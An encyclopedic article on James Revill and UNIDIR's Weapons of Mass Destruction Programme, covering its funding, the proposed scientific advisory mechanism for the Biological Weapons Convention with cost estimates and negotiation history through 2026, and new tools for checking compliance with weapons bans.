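# James Revill and UNIDIR's work on weapons of mass destruction and emerging technologies

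## James Revill, UNIDIR and the treaties its WMD Programme serves

James Revill is a specialist in biological and chemical arms control who heads the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Programme and the Space Security Programme at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that studies disarmament and advises the diplomats who negotiate it. It relies almost entirely on voluntary contributions. The WMD Programme covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Under Revill, it has studied how states that have banned a class of weapon can keep up with the science behind it, whether new tools could help them detect violations and, more recently, the effects of artificial intelligence (AI).

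Revill took his doctorate at the University of Bradford on the evolution of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. While finishing it, he worked as a consultant to UNIDIR, according to the University of Sussex's *Dr James Revill*, and he held fellowships at the Landau Network Centro Volta in Italy and at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre. He then became a research fellow at Sussex with the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group on chemical and biological weapons. His official biography, UNIDIR's *James Revill*, lists his expertise as biological and chemical weapons, terrorism involving either, compliance, verification and improvised explosive devices. It does not list nuclear weapons, space or AI, so on those subjects he is better seen as the head of a team than as its specialist.

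The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, so states need other arrangements to give them more confidence in one another. This problem occupies much of Revill's later work and already appears in an early piece for UNIDIR, *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2012). In it, he took up an idea that states had begun to debate at a BWC conference the previous December. In peer review, states examine how a fellow member carries out its obligations, and several international organisations already do this in some form. Revill looked at how it works elsewhere, what a BWC version would require, and how it might help or harm the treaty.

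Revill's biography does not say when he took over the WMD Programme, but he was leading it by 2021, when its full name was Weapons of Mass Destruction and Other Strategic Weapons. In August 2026, UNIDIR's *Our people* still listed him as its head, and also as head of the Space Security Programme. The two programmes still have separate remits and staff. The staffing table in UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) shows ten full-time posts for WMD in 2025 and four and a half for Space Security, with no separate head for Space Security.

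The programme has only ten posts to cover three classes of weapon: Revill's own, two senior researchers, two researchers, two associate researchers, a research assistant, a project coordinator and the equivalent of one administrator. In 2021, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2022), it had four lines of work: reducing nuclear risk, verifying nuclear disarmament, strengthening the norm against chemical and biological weapons, and maintaining a dialogue among senior experts on nuclear arms control. By 2025 it was also studying how nuclear-armed states perceive risk and which new technologies, especially AI, might make biological weapons easier to obtain.

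### What UNIDIR can do, and who pays

UNIDIR can research questions, hold open or closed meetings, train diplomats and advise the chairs of negotiations. It can also put forward ideas that no government is yet willing to propose. It has no vote in treaty meetings and no power to carry out inspections. Its publications express their authors' own views, so a proposal in one of them is not a proposal of the United Nations or of the states that funded it. A Board of Trustees approves the institute's programme of work, and its Director reports every year to the UN General Assembly.

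UNIDIR's budget is tight. It received $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million the year before, and spent $13.6 million, covering the difference with funds it had carried over. On a cautious projection, it will spend $4.2 million more than it receives in 2027. The UN's regular budget contributed about $786,000 in 2025, which pays for the Director, one senior administrator, quarterly briefings for diplomats and three events a year outside the richer countries, but not for programme heads. An assessment in December 2024 found that the regular budget ought to cover five more posts, including three heads of programme. Since then, the UN has been cutting budgets and UNIDIR has been arguing to keep its existing contribution.

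These accounts list sums by donor, not by programme, so they don't show who pays for the WMD Programme's biological work. The European Union funds Watchtower, a 2025–2028 project that monitors science and technology relevant to disarmament. The EU was also the largest donor to the institute as a whole in 2025, giving $2.03 million, followed by Germany with $1.97 million. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave between $900,000 and $1 million, and Canada gave about $750,000.

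The accounts show no sign that a donor has bought a finding, though they would be unlikely to show it if one had. Donors are more likely to influence which subjects UNIDIR studies. They tied 44 per cent of their 2025 money tightly to particular purposes and another 49 per cent more loosely to programmes, which left 7 per cent for UNIDIR to spend as it saw fit. A question that no donor cares about will probably go unstudied. UNIDIR told the General Assembly in 2024 that the decline in unearmarked funds was a risk to its autonomy, and in 2015 it had said that without a secure institutional base, autonomy was "an illusion".

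Conversely, UNIDIR also argues that support from every region and from all five permanent members of the Security Council both reflects and reinforces its independence. The argument has some merit, since a report that plainly served one bloc would put the others' support at risk. But the sums are very uneven. In 2025 China gave $20,000 and Russia $100,000, while the United States gave about $150,000 and got a refund of twice that. Most of the money comes from Europe, with the EU and Germany together supplying over a third of all voluntary contributions.

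### Three treaties and the rule of consensus

The BWC bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. Its operative articles do not mention use, but *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Krasny, 2024) explains that the preamble, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and a later understanding among the parties cover it. (Jaroslav Krasny is a UNIDIR researcher, and he thanks Revill for comments on the paper.) No organization checks compliance. States exchange yearly reports on relevant activities, known as confidence-building measures, and a small UN secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, helps them with the paperwork and with national laws. In the 1990s, states tried to add verification to the treaty. A group of experts identified 21 possible measures, and negotiators then spent years on a binding protocol, which failed in 2001, largely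 because the United States objected.

The BWC covers biological weapons made with new technology. Article I applies to any biological agent or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so there is no list of forbidden germs to update. A virus designed with an AI model and assembled from synthetic DNA is covered if its purpose is hostile, as is anthrax taken from an infected animal, but neither is covered if the purpose is to make a vaccine.

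Defining a weapon by purpose makes it hard to identify, because purpose is hard to see. A laboratory that grows a dangerous pathogen to test a drug may look, from outside, much like one that grows it to kill people. Krasny points out that counting material, a mainstay of verification under other treaties, has limited use here. A living agent multiplies, so a small legitimate stock can become a large one quickly. Because the definition depends on purpose, AI does not change the legal question, but it may change how many people can make a weapon and how well others could detect it. The WMD Programme works on both questions.

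BWC states hold a meeting of states parties in Geneva every year and a review conference roughly every five years, where they assess the treaty and decide on further work. The Ninth Review Conference, in late 2022, set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention to recommend measures on international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for a state that comes under attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. In December 2023 the group discussed verification, the first time in more than twenty years that a BWC forum had done so. The group is the forum that matters most for Revill's programme because papers on scientific advice or compliance can address specific items on its agenda.

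The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes much further. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and it obliges states to destroy the ones they have. It too defines the weapon by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals that states must declare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations, and its inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants. The OPCW is based in The Hague, where its members hold their yearly conferences. This matters in practice for UNIDIR, because BWC delegates work a few minutes from its offices in Geneva, whereas many of the officials who follow the CWC are at embassies in the Netherlands.

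The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain in three parts. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five states that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspects the nuclear material of the states without weapons, but no comparable body checks whether the other five are disarming. Review conferences take place about every five years, normally in New York, and the preparatory meetings between them also take place in Geneva and Vienna.

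Decisions at BWC and NPT conferences need consensus, so a single objection can block a text. States tolerate the rule because few governments would let a majority rewrite their security obligations. The CWC's rules allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, though its review conferences still aim for an agreed text. The NPT review conference of 2022 and the CWC review conference of 2023 both ended without a final document. The BWC review conference of 2022 did adopt one, but only after dropping the usual article-by-article review, because delegations could not agree on how to record recent allegations of weapons research. They kept the forward-looking part, which included the Working Group. Anyone designing a proposal for these bodies has to consider which state might object strongly enough to block it, and a technically weaker scheme may well be the one adopted.

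### How the programme's work reaches delegates

UNIDIR times much of its work to the treaties' conferences. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference*, which set out the questions facing delegates, came out in April 2021, more than a year and a half before they met. The catalogue at nonproliferation.eu lists Revill, John Borrie, Richard Lennane and Emma Saunders as its authors. Such a guide is most useful to a delegation that has no biologist and little past experience with the treaty. UNIDIR followed up in 2023 with a paper that compared the latest review conferences of all three treaties.

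UNIDIR holds events between conferences, many of them on the margins of official meetings. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) described dialogues ranging from scientific advice to practical tools. In November 2026 UNIDIR announced a webinar, *Putting the disarmament machinery to work for nuclear risk reduction* (2026), to review what states had proposed. The same week, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled ones.

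UNIDIR also briefs all five of the UN's regional groups, the blocs in which member states caucus, every quarter. The briefings are one of the few activities that the regular budget pays for, at $17,023 in 2025. They reach nearly every government, but the WMD Programme has to share them. Of the four subjects in 2025, only the coming NPT review conference was in its field; the others were craft-produced weapons, cyberviolence, and sexual violence in armed conflict.

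The BWC Advanced Education Course goes deeper with far fewer people. Suppose a diplomat from a small mission has just inherited the BWC file.

1. She joins a group of about 25 diplomats and scientists, most of them from the global South, for a course that lasts five months and is partly online.
2. The group then spends a week together in Geneva, where she works through a simulation exercise and can make her mistakes at no cost to her government.
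3. During that week she also meets the Working Group itself, and so sees the real negotiation and the people who conduct it.
4. Back at her desk, she has to prepare a statement on national implementation. Article IV of the BWC obliges every party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory, which usually means criminal law along with rules for laboratories. She turns to UNIDIR's BWC National Implementation Measures Database, an online collection of what states have done to meet that duty, and looks up how countries with a similar legal system have gone about it.
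5. She can then bring examples to the meeting, or send them to her capital as models for a bill.

The attendance figure comes from UNIDIR and counts the people who took the course in 2025. The course and the database make the later steps possible, but the figure doesn't measure how often delegates reach them.

### The other programme that works on AI

UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, led by Giacomo Persi Paoli, does most of the institute's work on AI. It had 20.5 posts in 2025, about twice as many as the WMD Programme. UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* describes the programme's remit as reducing the threats to international security from digital transformation. In practice, it covers cyber security, autonomous weapons and the military use of AI, such as an army using AI to pick targets. In 2025 it held the institute's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which more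 than 500 people attended in Geneva and about 6,000 online. Revill's WMD Programme gets involved when a technology bears on the nuclear, chemical or biological treaties. For example, his staff would generally handle the risk of an AI model helping someone design a toxin.

The work of the WMD and Security and Technology programmes still overlaps. UNIDIR's report on 2025 lists cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological data and laboratories from hackers, under Security and Technology. It also lists Watchtower there, although UNIDIR describes that project as shared among programmes. The overlap extends to nuclear risk. In May 2021 the WMD Programme held a two-day conference on the technologies entangled with modern nuclear arsenals. Revill, Alisha Anand and Persi Paoli wrote UNIDIR's June 2021 study on how BWC states might review science and technology.

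## Designing a scientific advisory mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention

Article XII of the BWC requires review conferences to take account of new science, but they meet only about every five years. States have tried holding meetings of experts between conferences. In 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, criticized these meetings because states fixed the topics five years ahead, non-specialists did too much of the talking, and specific questions went unanswered. Governments had been proposing other ways to review science since 1980, when Argentina suggested a periodic evaluation. None of the proposals had produced a standing body by 2021, when *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, by Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, set out options for the Ninth Review Conference.

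The study was a joint project of UNIDIR, the BWC's Implementation Support Unit and the German government. Staff from UNIDIR's WMD Programme and its Security and Technology Programme wrote it, and Germany helped to fund both programmes. Germany had also proposed a forum of 21 experts in 2019, together with the Netherlands and Sweden. Revill and colleagues treat that design as one proposal among several and do not ultimately endorse it, so the funding does not seem to have influenced the result.

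### What states told UNIDIR

The authors reviewed 20 advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, and read the proposals states had made at BWC meetings. They then sent an anonymous survey to all 183 states parties and followed up by email and telephone. Forty-two states answered. A few sent conflicting answers from different departments, and the authors asked them to settle on one set.

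Of the 42 states, 39 called a mechanism "essential" or "important". They were split on who should sit on it, with 23 wanting a limited number of participants, most often between 10 and 30, and 12 wanting some form of open participation. Thirty-seven of the 38 states that rated recommendations called them "essential" or "important", and 24 of 40 wanted any report to include minority views.

Revill and colleagues warn that the sample is not statistically representative of the 183 states parties. Seventeen replies came from the Western Group, seven from the Eastern European Group and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states, by far the largest of the BWC's three regional groups. Western states therefore make up a much larger share of the respondents than of the treaty's membership. States that favoured the idea also had more reason to reply. The survey shows that a mechanism had supporters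 in every region, but not that nine in ten states parties wanted one.

Because the BWC works by consensus, the three doubters may matter more than the 39 supporters. Two called a mechanism "somewhat important" and one "not important", according to The Trench's *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube*, an analysis of how states might reach agreement. The doubters said a mechanism made little sense while the BWC had no verification, or before states had created a body to carry out Article X, which promises cooperation in the peaceful uses of biology. The Trench guesses that the state answering "not important" was Iran, which had argued in a 2015 working paper that only a body created by a legally binding agreement should monitor science for the BWC.

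Supporters also differed on what a mechanism should deal with. Sixteen of 17 non-aligned states thought it should deal with international cooperation, compared with seven of 16 Western states. But all 41 states that answered thought it should deal with the risks of new science.

### Three designs

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which serves the chemical weapons treaty, is the model diplomats know best. The OPCW's Director-General appoints its 25 members from candidates nominated by states, for three-year terms that can be renewed once. The board usually answers questions from the Director-General, who passes its advice to the member states. When a subject needs more expertise than the members have, the board can set up a temporary working group or hold a workshop with outside chemists. Securing the members' independence has been harder. Katie Smallwood, whose doctoral thesis Revill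 and colleagues cite, found that some members had very close relationships with their national delegations.

The BWC has no director-general, so it can't simply copy this board. Someone else would have to choose the experts and decide what to ask them, and any state may suspect that person of favouring a rival. The three designs in the study differ largely in how they address this problem.

A limited-participation mechanism would have 20 to 30 experts, nominated by states, who would serve for up to two three-year terms. The review conference would set their questions, and the chairs of the BWC's yearly meetings could add more between review conferences. The experts would meet in Geneva for a week and again for three days to draft a technical report, with recommendations where appropriate.

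The main attraction is continuity, since members would have time to learn what diplomats need. But 25 people can't cover all of biology, let alone the computing now used with it. The study proposes adding temporary working groups or a roster of outside specialists, which the OPCW's experience suggests should work. Its answer to the objection of principle is weaker. One state wrote in the survey that all parties have the right to join any discussion under the convention, and rotating a seat among a region's members would still leave some of them out at any given time.

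Under open participation, any state could send one or two experts for one week a year, at its own expense. The review conference would give the group a broad mandate. A state with a concern could take it to the chair of the annual meeting, who would work with the group's leaders and the Implementation Support Unit to turn it into a question that scientists can answer. The participants would finish their report online.

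Open participation brings in more knowledge and spreads awareness of the treaty. The risk is that governments send whomever they like and the discussion turns political. A changing group of experts, many of them new to the BWC, may also struggle to write usable advice. Revill and colleagues propose instructing participants to stay technical and act independently, but this is a weak safeguard when participants' own governments pay for their travel. They also propose sponsoring 20 experts from poorer countries, since otherwise only those who could afford to attend could take part.

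**The hybrid.** The process would have five steps:

1. Experts nominated by states, along with some from outside government, meet for an open week.
2. An official from the Implementation Support Unit writes a factual report of what they said.
3. The report goes to all states and to a committee of 20 experts, whom the chair of the annual meeting selects from states' nominees.
4. The committee turns the report into short briefings, works out the implications and makes recommendations where it can.
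5. Its leaders present the results to the annual meeting of states parties.

The study acknowledges that the hybrid would take more organising, but argues that the two simpler designs would differ less in practice than they appear to, because a small board would end up consulting outsiders and many states would never send anyone to an open meeting. That seems right. However, the hybrid would shift the dispute over membership to the committee, which does the politically sensitive writing, and the study does not explain who would choose the questions the hybrid considers.

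### What it would cost

The study's yearly estimates, with similar items added together, are as follows.

| Item | Limited | Open | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts' travel and subsistence | $166,150 | $82,400 | $155,408 |
| Meeting rooms | $6,160 | $3,850 | $6,160 |
| Translation of documents | $44,200 | $44,200 | $49,725 |
| One full-time UN post | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| **Total** | **$405,090** | **$319,030** | **$399,873** |

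The largest expense in every design is one experienced official in the Implementation Support Unit, who accounts for 47 per cent of the total in the limited and hybrid designs and 59 per cent in the open one. Cost is a poor reason for choosing between the limited and open designs, because the limited one would cost $329,630, only $10,600 more than the open one, if its group drafted its report online instead of meeting a second time.

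The open design looks cheapest partly because the estimate leaves out most of its travel costs. The $82,400 covers travel for 20 sponsored experts, and governments pay for all other participants. If 100 states each sent one expert, the 80 unsponsored experts would cost their governments about $330,000 at the same average fare and allowance, more than the whole budget in the table.

Revill and colleagues argue that many states would pay less than $100 a year. BWC members share common costs according to the UN scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. If they shared the full $405,090 this way, any state with a share below about 0.025 per cent would pay under $100. A state at the scale's minimum of 0.001 per cent would pay about $4, and one at its maximum of 22 per cent about $89,000. The claim therefore holds for the many states with small shares, though a few large contributors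 would pay most of the total. States may still oppose a small increase in costs. In 2011, according to The Trench, Spain blocked a modest increase to enlarge the Implementation Support Unit, despite a common EU position.

The authors call their figures illustrative, and the figures need some correction, though not enough to change the order of magnitude. They leave out interpretation, which could be a serious expense for an open meeting in the UN's six languages. The hybrid's table includes travel to a three-day meeting for 25 experts, although the text describes a committee of 20. Removing five travellers at the table's average cost would save $14,630 and bring the total to about $385,000. The tables also list the cost of a week in Geneva for 20 experts from poorer countries as $82,400 in the open design and $77,400 in the hybrid, without explaining the difference.

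### From the study to a negotiating text

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, but did not choose a design and asked the Working Group for recommendations. In 2024 scientists held a trial of an advisory body in Trieste, with AI as the test question. Such a trial can help show whether experts can produce useful advice, but governments still had to agree on who would appoint the experts and to whom they would report.

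Before the Working Group's August 2025 session, its Chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a first full text of its recommendations, except those on the scientific mechanism and a proposed mechanism for cooperation under Article X. He left those two out so that he could negotiate them in parallel, according to CBW Events (2025), a series of reports from BWC meetings. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Chair issued that October, included both. The group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but did not adopt the report, and Guthrie (2025) noted that this also removed the pressure for a substantive meeting of states parties that month. The negotiators met again in February and August 2026.

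By August they were arguing about details. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) follows the session day by day. The draft now has a Review Group, a smaller Reporting Committee and temporary working groups, and its experts would serve as individuals. Delegates made progress on several points:

- The Review Group would report to states every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Some delegations had wanted only the review conference to consider reports.
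- Temporary working groups would exist "for a specific time".
- Delegates agreed a general paragraph on the topics that the Review Group would discuss.
- On the last day they agreed three paragraphs on the composition of the Reporting Committee. If a seat fell vacant, states would meet informally to fill it, which avoids paying for a formal meeting.

When Niger proposed that the choice of experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation", the United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on the disputed wording. Delegations had also not agreed on how to deal with an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or whether the state that nominated the expert should share the blame. The Chair had set aside two larger disputes that affect the mechanism, over the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting of states parties.

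The dispute over consensus could decide how useful the mechanism is. If the Reporting Committee could act only by consensus, one member might be able to keep an unwelcome finding out of a report. Recording disagreement instead would let the report go ahead and show states where the experts differed. Speakers recommended this at a dialogue that UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held on 20 August, during the session. According to Lopez Conte, they cited the experience of other advisory bodies and said recorded dissent was legitimate and often more useful. They also cited the OPCW board, whose members serve in a personal capacity, as an example, and urged scientists to write short briefs for diplomats. The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists speakers from the OPCW board, the United Nations University and the International Science Council. It does not list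 Revill, though he spoke at a related event the next day.

UNIDIR's account of the dialogue describes the mechanism under negotiation as a hybrid of an open-ended body and a smaller reporting committee. As in the 2021 study, the larger group would discuss the science, the smaller one would handle the reporting, and states would receive results every year. In the study, the chair of the annual meeting picks the committee, whereas the 2026 draft has states fill its vacancies. The study budgeted for one new official. The October 2025 draft would add three, taking the Implementation Support Unit to seven, but they would work on the whole set of reforms. At the study's rate for a single post, the three would cost about $566,000 a year, more than any of the study's three designs.

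None of this proves that delegates took the idea from UNIDIR. The German proposal of 2019 had already combined a forum of 21 with a roster of up to 60 other experts, and the OPCW board had long drawn on outside workshops. Anyone trying to satisfy both states that wanted a small body and states that wanted an open one might have arrived at the same compromise. UNIDIR's influence is plausible because it had good access to the negotiations. Its partner in the study, the Implementation Support Unit, is the secretariat of the Working Group, and Meyer discussed his draft at a UNIDIR webinar shortly before the August 2025 session. Establishing that influence would require more direct evidence, such as a working paper that credits the study for the two-part design or a negotiator's account of where the design came from.

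### Does it need a package?

Revill and colleagues conclude that a mechanism was unlikely to win consensus at the Ninth Review Conference unless it was part of a wider package that reflected every state's interests. Their survey supports this, since the doubters tied their position to verification or Article X. Later negotiations support it too. The review conference used matching language to call for the scientific mechanism and the cooperation mechanism. Under the October 2025 draft, the steering group for cooperation would coordinate with the scientific body so that new discoveries lead to new joint projects. In August 2026, negotiators reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

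The test is incomplete because states have not tried to adopt the scientific mechanism alone. Putting it in a package does not guarantee success either. In 2016 the President of the Eighth Review Conference included an open-ended science review in a draft set of decisions, and the conference ended without agreement on future work. A package can also delay the parts that are nearly ready, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until states accept the whole report. A dispute over sanctions or verification could therefore block a scientific body that almost everyone accepts. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Russia, at least, does not oppose scientific advice in principle, since it proposed its own 20-member committee in 2016.

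A bargain may also require concessions that states are unwilling to make. In 2015 Iran argued that a scientific body should rest on a legally binding agreement, while in August 2026 the United States questioned references to legally binding measures in the section on verification. The draft tries to resolve this disagreement by assigning verification to a new working group, which would discuss such measures without any promise to adopt them. This looks like a sensible compromise, but it gives Iran much less than it asked for in 2015.

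By the end of the August session, states had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) still described the timetable as tight. It reported that individual delegates had talked of moving the work to another forum if the negotiations failed, and suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, as a possible forum. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so scientific advice would no longer have to wait for a deal on cooperation, but it would be separated from the treaty that covers the development and production of weapons. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 review conference, told delegates that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

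The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. The group had not yet adopted its final report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a video address that day that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat from biological weapons. The annual meeting of states parties, due on 14–16 December, is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Even if the negotiators agree, the mechanism will not exist until that conference, or a special one called earlier, decides to create it.

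## Using new technology to check compliance with weapons bans

A scientific body could tell BWC states what biology now makes possible, but not whether one of them is breaking the treaty. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its owner plans to use it for.

States tried and failed to add inspections to the treaty after the Gulf War of 1991 drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons. They first asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to assess possible measures. VEREX reported in 1993 that a combination of its 21 measures would help, though some of the equipment was not yet good enough. A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Its last full draft still had more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats used to mark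 disputed wording. The chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text, which the United States rejected in July 2001 as ineffective. It also feared that the protocol would expose secrets of its biodefence work, and American drug and biotechnology companies worried about their own secrets.

In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) give a more mixed account of the talks' collapse than the usual one, which blames the United States. Other major powers shared some of the American worries, while China, Iran and five other states wanted to keep negotiating on the bracketed draft. Borrie and Lennane, who took part in the talks as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia, concede that the group was some way from agreement when it broke up.

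### Verification without the old protocol

The 2022 paper, which Norway funded, argues against simply reviving the protocol. The protocol's drafters had mainly wanted to catch secret government programmes that were making enough material to matter on a battlefield. A few months after the talks collapsed, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms. Historical research has suggested that most state programmes produced weapons better suited to small covert attacks than to war. A regime that looks for large factories could miss both these programmes and attacks like the anthrax letters.

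The tools for checking compliance have also improved. Commercial satellite images showed details 5 to 10 metres across in the early 1990s and 30 centimetres across by 2022. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so investigators can find a pathogen they didn't know to look for. Microbial forensics, which traces a germ to its source, advanced a great deal after the anthrax letters. Revill and colleagues do not think any of these tools would be enough alone, and they doubt that even a combination would reliably expose small-scale work.

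They propose three things:

- States should set up a "VEREX 2.0", open to all of them, to reassess the old measures and examine new ones. It would also consider terrorism, covert attacks and suspicious outbreaks of disease.
- States should agree in advance how to raise and investigate a suspicion. Article V of the BWC provides for consultation and Article VI for complaints to the UN Security Council, but neither sets out a procedure for inspecting a suspect laboratory.
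- They should support both with a larger secretariat, a scientific review body, better yearly reports and more help for poorer countries with peaceful biology.

The second proposal matters most because sequencing machines are of little use to investigators who have no agreed way to enter a laboratory. The UN Secretary-General can already investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but no equivalent exists for a laboratory that may be developing or stockpiling them. This proposal is also the least complete part of the paper. It suggests that states might begin with a political commitment to accept investigations, but a guilty state could then refuse one without breaking the law. A permanent member of the Security Council can also veto action on a complaint against itself, a problem the authors acknowledge but can't solve within the BWC.

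### What states discussed in December 2023

Revill found the Working Group's three days of talks on verification constructive, he wrote in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, a March 2024 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Delegates recognised that open-source information and microbial forensics offered possibilities that negotiators in the 1990s had lacked. But many governments were still early in their thinking, and they disagreed about what verification was, what it was for and how much it should cover.

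Revill sees a gap between what is technically possible and what states consider politically feasible and affordable. Routine inspections are one example. The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out 2,975 verification missions in 2022, and before the pandemic the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year, so treaty bodies can do routine inspections. Russia and China were among the states that supported some form of routine industry inspection for the BWC, but the United States doubted its value, partly because there are so many places to inspect. Some 17,000 institutions published biology papers in 2022, and at the OPCW's pace, inspectors would need about 70 years to visit each one once. Inspectors would not need to visit most of them, but someone would have to choose which ones to inspect.

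The BWC also has far less money than its chemical and nuclear counterparts. Its entire budget for 2023 was $2.1 million. The OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections in 2022, about 15 times as much, and the nuclear agency allocated more than $166 million.

Some delegations also wanted a clearer definition of a biological weapon. Revill points out that the CWC supplements its definition with lists of chemicals and threshold quantities, and that the failed protocol had included a list of agents. A list could guide states on what to declare and inspectors on where to start, without narrowing the ban. But it would take a long time to negotiate and might omit new or altered agents. Thresholds would be of little use because living agents multiply quickly.

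The Working Group had only seven days for compliance and verification through the end of 2025, so Revill suggested supplementing its work with a new technical group, along the lines of VEREX 2.0, and trial inspections by volunteer states from different regions. Trial inspections had helped negotiators design the CWC's verification system. They seem the most useful idea in the article, because states have argued for decades about how intrusive and informative a visit to a biological plant would be, and they would learn more from a few dozen visits than from another round of statements.

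### Experience from chemical weapons

Chemical weapons inspectors have tried many of these tools in the field. *Science and Technology for Monitoring and Investigation of WMD Compliance* (Borrett, Hanham and colleagues, 2020) collects four essays on the subject. Nearly all of its 21 contributors are from outside UNIDIR. Revill and Borrie edited the paper and wrote the closing section.

Veronica Borrett and 16 other members of an OPCW working group explain how inspectors work when a site is too dangerous to visit. In Syria, the OPCW installed remote monitoring at 12 declared production facilities. At some dangerous sites, it had Syrian government staff film the destruction work with sealed video cameras that logged their GPS position. Inspectors can also send in drones that carry chemical detectors or collect samples, and a laser scan lets them re-examine a scene after they have left it. These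 methods depend on a treaty that obliges states to declare their weapons and an organisation with staff to check, but they don't depend on AI.

Jonathan Forman, the OPCW's science policy adviser until 2019, wrote the essay on AI. Most of his uses were possibilities that the OPCW had not yet adopted:

- **Recognising controlled chemicals.** The CWC's lists name 63 chemicals and also cover whole families of related molecules, which may run to trillions. Software that recognises a family from a molecule's structure could help a customs officer who has no chemistry.
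- **Identifying an unknown substance.** Laboratories confirm a chemical by comparing it with a reference sample. An algorithm could instead predict the whole molecule from the fragments that a mass spectrometer detects, which would help when no reference exists.
- **Finding traces of an attack.** Chlorine leaves no recognised marker in people or plants exposed to it. With enough examples, a machine-learning system might learn the chemical pattern that it leaves in vegetation. With too few, a system could still flag plants whose chemistry looked unusual beside unexposed ones.
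- **Spotting old munitions.** A phone app trained on photographs could help disposal crews recognise chemical shells.

Forman was cautious about all this because algorithms can fail when real cases differ from the examples they were trained on, and realistic data on chemical attacks are scarce. He doubted that states or companies would yet accept an inspection of a factory's electronic records in place of a visit. In the closing section, Revill and Borrie add that states are unlikely to accept results from a system whose workings nobody can explain. AI has improved greatly since 2020, but a suspicious government would still need evidence it can examine.

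The essay on biology, by Gunnar Jeremias of Hamburg University, concerns customs records. In the early 1990s, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq's consumption of imported culture media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria, had risen from half a tonne to 40 tonnes, one of their first clues to its weapons programme. Anyone can now search for such a jump in a free UN trade database. But the database omits smuggled goods and anything a country makes for itself, and an increase that stands out in a country with little biotechnology would go unnoticed in one with a large drug industry. Of roughly 40 items on the inspectors' watch lists, only culture media had its own customs code. In 2007 and 2013, states rejected proposals for more detailed codes.

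### Tools shown in August 2026

The day after their dialogue on scientific advice, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held a second event, on practical tools for the convention. Revill spoke at it, but the tools came from other organisations. According to Lopez Conte, some were in use and others were still being developed.

VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in treaty verification, and King's College London had adapted a method that nuclear inspectors use. They mapped the routes a state might take from acquiring an agent to having a weapon, and listed what an outsider might observe at each step. Iraq's imports of culture media would be one example. They then asked which measures would detect each sign. When they tested the BWC's existing yearly reports this way, they found significant gaps. The method does not detect anything itself, but it gives negotiators a much-needed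 way to compare measures by the confidence they provide, their cost and their intrusiveness.

RAND, an American research organisation, presented a risk index for AI tools used in biology, such as programs that design proteins. The index grades each tool so governments can identify the most dangerous ones early and leave ordinary research alone. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, showed a map of the world's DNA synthesis providers, which make DNA to order, and free screening software called the Common Mechanism. Providers can use the software to check orders for risky sequences against more than 50 sets of regulations. The index and the software mainly help governments and companies stop private misuse. They would do less against a government that wanted a weapon, since it could build its own AI tools and make its own DNA.

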